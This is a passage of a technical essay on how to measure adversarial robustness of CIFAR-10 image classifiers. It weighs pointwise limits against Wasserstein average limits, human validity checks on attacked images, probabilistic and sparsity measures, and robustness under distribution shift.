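The trouble is the size of ε. With $N$ images of $n$ pixel values each, the results that Bai and colleagues rely on are

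$$\mathbb E\big[W_p\big]\le K N^{-1/n},\qquad \Pr\big[W_p\ge\varepsilon\big]\le K e^{-KN\varepsilon^n},$$

where $K$ is a constant that depends on $p$ and $n$. For CIFAR-10, $n$ is 3,072. The 50,000 training images give $N^{-1/n}\approx0.9965$, so the first bound is about a third of one per cent smaller than it would be for a single image. Halving it would take about $10^{925}$ times as many images. In the second bound, $\varepsilon^n$ at 8/255 is about $10^{-4619}$, so the exponential is practically 1 unless $K$ is astronomically large. Since $K$ must be at least 1 for the bound to hold at ε = 0, it says only that a probability is no greater than some number above 1.

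Photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so real datasets may converge much faster than this. Bai and colleagues also cite a result by Gao that, under extra assumptions, does not depend on the dimension, and they leave testing their own guarantee to future work. But even if images varied in only 20 dimensions, $N^{-1/n}$ would still be 0.58 for 50,000 images. Two different photographs usually differ by far more than 8 brightness levels, so sampling error cannot justify that radius.

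If the classifier has never seen the 10,000 test images, its accuracy on them estimates its accuracy on $D$ with a standard error of at most half a percentage point, so an evaluator doesn't need a Wasserstein ball to account for sampling error.

That leaves the possibility that future images come from a different distribution, which I take to be the best version of the argument.

A ball around the test set is a natural way to express that possibility. In the worst test set within that ball, however, the images closest to an error have moved straight to it, and a change in weather or a new camera doesn't move images that way. The pointwise limit already covers the simplest shifts, such as adding the same slight tint to every picture, which moves them all by the same amount. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) notes that pointwise robust risk is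 an upper bound on the worst risk under such shifts of the mean.

### Who could share a budget between images

An attacker trying to get one photograph past a filter can change only that photograph. If it needs a change of 20 levels and the operator would notice anything above 8, it doesn't help that a stranger's photograph needs only 2. An average limit lets the attacker add the unused part of the stranger's allowance to their own. The pointwise figure is therefore the relevant one for a lone attacker with a random image.

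The best reply is that an average limit fits an attacker who controls many images and cares about a total across them. Suppose a website flags an altered image with a probability of 1% for each brightness level of change. Someone who submits 10,000 images with a mean change of 8 levels should expect 800 flags, however the changes are divided among the images. If this attacker can tolerate 800 flags, an order-1 limit of 8 is exactly right, and the best plan is to flip the nearest images first. An order-2 limit would be right if the chance of a flag grew with the square of the change. A pointwise limit would be right if changes of up to 8 levels were never noticed and larger ones always were.

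An average limit can therefore describe a real attacker if the detector is of the right kind. Le and colleagues justify their average limit by certificates, not by a penalty of this kind. The attacker in the example would also have to submit the whole test set. An attacker who could choose which images to submit would send only the easy ones, and what would matter then is how many images have a misclassified point very close by.

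Another possible defence is that some pictures can hide more change than others, as a forest hides more than a clear sky. This is a fair argument for unequal limits, but the average limit allows larger changes according to where the classifier's errors lie, so a clear sky gets a change of 20 levels if it takes that much to make the classifier mislabel it.

### Whether the picture still shows the same thing

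Apart from errors that pointwise attacks missed, every additional error under an average limit is on an image changed by more than ε. In the October experiments, most searches could change an image by up to 4ε, or 32 brightness levels, which is an eighth of the full range. If a picture of a frog is changed so much that it no longer looks like a frog, a classifier that doesn't call it a frog has not made a mistake.

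One reply is that few images change that much. At most a quarter of the test set's weight can move by 4ε or more at order 1, and at most a sixteenth at order 2. Bisection also shortens the changes. This reduces the problem, but an average limit still requires labels to stay correct for changes beyond 8 levels, and there is evidence that they sometimes become wrong within 8.

That evidence comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. They then showed the 2,629 attacked images that the network misclassified to three team members and GPT-4. Each rater chose a class and marked their confidence as high or low. The three people then did the same for the unaltered versions.

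Human raters classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their average accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered images. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of its four raters named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 28%, were invalid. In 39% of those, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network because the attack had made the image look like that class. The rest showed no clear object.

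Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The higher figure is probably too generous, because AutoAttack returns any error it finds, and another version of the same image might fool the network while still plainly showing the original class. The correct figure is 73.71% if all 727 invalid images have such a version, and 80.98% if none do and they all count as successes. The pointwise figure for this network is therefore 0 to 7.3 points too low, provided that the raters were right.

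The raters' judgments may be unreliable. Only three people, all from the research team, rated the images, and they got more than a tenth of the unaltered versions wrong. The network had mislabelled about 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack, so some were probably unclear to begin with. The rule is lenient, though, since one confident rater is enough to keep an image.

An effect of even a couple of points would be larger than the reductions from better searches. On the same network, the best ensemble in Le and colleagues' February results lowered AutoAttack's figure by 0.17 points. The effect may be much smaller on weaker networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so the problem should be worst at the top of the leaderboard.

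It also matters a great deal for the average limit. Le and colleagues' order-1 attack left this network with 32.90% accuracy, and nearly all of the extra errors are on images changed by more than 8 levels. Nobody appears to have shown those images to people, so it is unclear how many of the network's answers on them are really errors.

### How common errors are within the radius

An image fails the pointwise test however rare its misclassified versions are. Several researchers have argued that this is too pessimistic.

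Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, put random noise and deliberate attack on one scale. For each image, they take

$$\Big(\mathbb E_{\delta}\big[\ell(x+\delta,y)^{\,q}\big]\Big)^{1/q},$$

where δ is a random perturbation, for instance one drawn evenly from everything within ε. At $q=1$ this is the average loss under noise, and as $q$ grows it approaches the worst loss. If the loss is 10 on 1% of perturbations and 0.1 on the rest, the measure is 0.2 at $q=1$, 1.0 at $q=2$, 6.3 at $q=10$ and 10 in the limit. The average here is over perturbations of one image, whereas the Wasserstein order $p$ concerns how changes are shared among images.

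They object that the worst case may overestimate the risk from regions so small that they are effectively of "measure zero". Random sampling seldom lands in such regions, so they estimate the intermediate values with a sampler that starts from random noise and gradually favours perturbations with a higher loss. It is hard to say which $q$ to choose. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still finds no clear relationship between $q$ and the robustness of a classifier trained with it.

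Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use a setting that is easier to interpret. An image passes if the classifier is right on at least a share $1-\rho$ of random perturbations. These are their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 with ρ = 0.01, so that an image has to survive 99% of the noise:

| Training | Clean | Under PGD | Right on 99% of random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
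| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| TRADES | 80.42% | 48.54% | 78.65% |
| Rice and colleagues' method | 85.07% | 3.24% | 74.76% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

For the network trained with PGD, at least 35% of the test images have an error within the radius, but random noise almost never hits that error. If noise is the only danger, 47.07% seriously underestimates robustness.

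The last column is of very little use for judging robustness to an attacker. In the bottom row, the network that does best under noise is wrong on more than 99% of images under PGD. To see how both can be true, suppose the correct class's lead depends equally strongly on all 3,072 pixel values. An attacker pushes every value in the harmful direction, while most of the pushes in random noise cancel, so the attacker moves the lead $\sqrt{3\times3072}=96$ times as far as one standard deviation of the noise. If an attacker can cause an error with a twentieth of the limit, which is less than half a brightness level, the noise would have to move the lead by 4.8 standard deviations to cause the same error, which would happen less than once in a million tries.

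Robey and colleagues prove something similar for a simple model with two Gaussian classes. For any fixed ρ above zero, the accuracy lost by meeting their requirement approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows. They present this as an advantage of their approach, but it also means that the requirement is easy to meet in high dimensions.

Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, keep the attacker and ask how much freedom the attacker needs. In the maximum norm, their measure works like this:

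1. Pick a random perturbation that moves every pixel value by the full ε, up or down.
2. Put the pixel values in a random order.
3. Let a version of PGD change only the first $m$ of them, and find the smallest $m$ at which it causes an error.
4. Average over many random choices, generally 100.

They call the result adversarial sparsity. A high value means harmful perturbations are rare. If $k$ of the $2^{n}$ full-strength perturbations cause errors and are scattered at random, sparsity varies roughly as $n-\log_2 k$.

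Olivier and Raj illustrate the need for such a measure with an imaginary defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image. Its pointwise accuracy would be 0%, the same as with no defence, and researchers would call it broken. But by Olivier and Raj's own formula, removing 99% of the perturbations raises sparsity by only about $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 pixel values out of 3,072, which would barely hinder an attacker with access to the gradient.

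The CIFAR-10 findings only partly support the view that pointwise accuracy is too harsh. Data augmentation without adversarial training made harmful perturbations rarer, but not by enough to show in pointwise accuracy. However, most of the defences that strong attacks had broken did not reduce the number of harmful perturbations at all, so it was right to judge them harshly. Many gains on robustness benchmarks came from removing the last few harmful perturbations around images that were already almost robust, so these gains look larger in pointwise accuracy than in sparsity.

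### Robustness on shifted images and under other attacks

Other evidence suggests that pointwise figures overstate how robust classifiers will be in use. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, measured how changing the images or the type of attack affects robust accuracy. They tested 706 networks, 187 of which came from RobustBench or other published work.

For CIFAR-10, the changed images came from four similar collections of photographs and from fifteen kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. Li and colleagues attacked all these images at the usual limit of 8/255, using the minimum-margin attack because AutoAttack would have taken too long. They also ran six unfamiliar attacks on the ordinary test images. One limited the change to 12/255 in the maximum norm, and another limited it to 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. The other four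 recoloured the image, warped it, or limited the change by a perceptual distance.

Networks trained for the maximum norm lost 18 points of robust accuracy on average under each kind of change. The table gives four of them:

| Network | Ordinary test | Shifted images | Unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, WRN-70-16 | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| Rade, WRN-28-10 | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% |
| Carmon, WRN-28-10 | 59.8% | 36.7% | 31.1% |
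| Pang, WRN-34-20 | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% |

Part of the drop in robust accuracy on shifted images comes from errors the network makes even without an attack. The Wang network's clean accuracy fell from 93.2% on the ordinary test set to 76.0% on the shifted images. The network also became easier to attack. Of the images it labelled correctly before the attack, it still labelled 76% correctly under attack on the ordinary test set and 58% on the shifted one.

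Some of the remaining loss may not reflect a weakness in the classifier. If fog halves a picture's contrast, a change of 8 levels is as large relative to the remaining contrast as a change of 16 levels would be in the original. Robust accuracy fell by 30 points in fog and by 32 when contrast was reduced, much more than the average. Without a human study like Bartoldson and colleagues', we can't tell how many of those attacked pictures people could still recognise.

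The last column needs even more caution, because the six attacks have no common scale and each score depends on the limit chosen for it. One of them is the usual attack with a radius 50% larger, which must lower accuracy. The two perceptual attacks used a limit of 0.5, which Liang and colleagues had found far too loose for the network they tested. The column does show that robustness to one kind of change need not carry over to another. The Pang network is 17 points behind the Wang network on the ordinary test but 10 points ahead under unfamiliar attacks. Across all the networks, robust accuracy in the maximum norm was almost unrelated to robust accuracy under warping.

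Ordinary robust accuracy is a much better guide to robust accuracy on shifted images. For most of the shifts, a straight-line fit to the networks' ordinary robust accuracy explained more than 90% of the variation in their robust accuracy on shifted images. RobustBench's maintainers had seen the same pattern with 39 networks and three shifts, which Li and colleagues considered too narrow a basis for prediction. Extending Li and colleagues' line to a network with perfect robustness on the ordinary test gives only 66% on shifted images. This is a rough guess because no network is close to perfect robustness on the ordinary test.

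These losses are far larger than any that better searches have found at a fixed radius, but an average limit of 8/255 does not describe them either. Fog and blur change most images by much more than 8 levels, and they aren't concentrated on the images closest to an error. The pointwise figure is already a good predictor of performance on shifted images. Wasserstein robust accuracy would be useful for this purpose if it predicted better, which researchers could test by computing it for the same networks.
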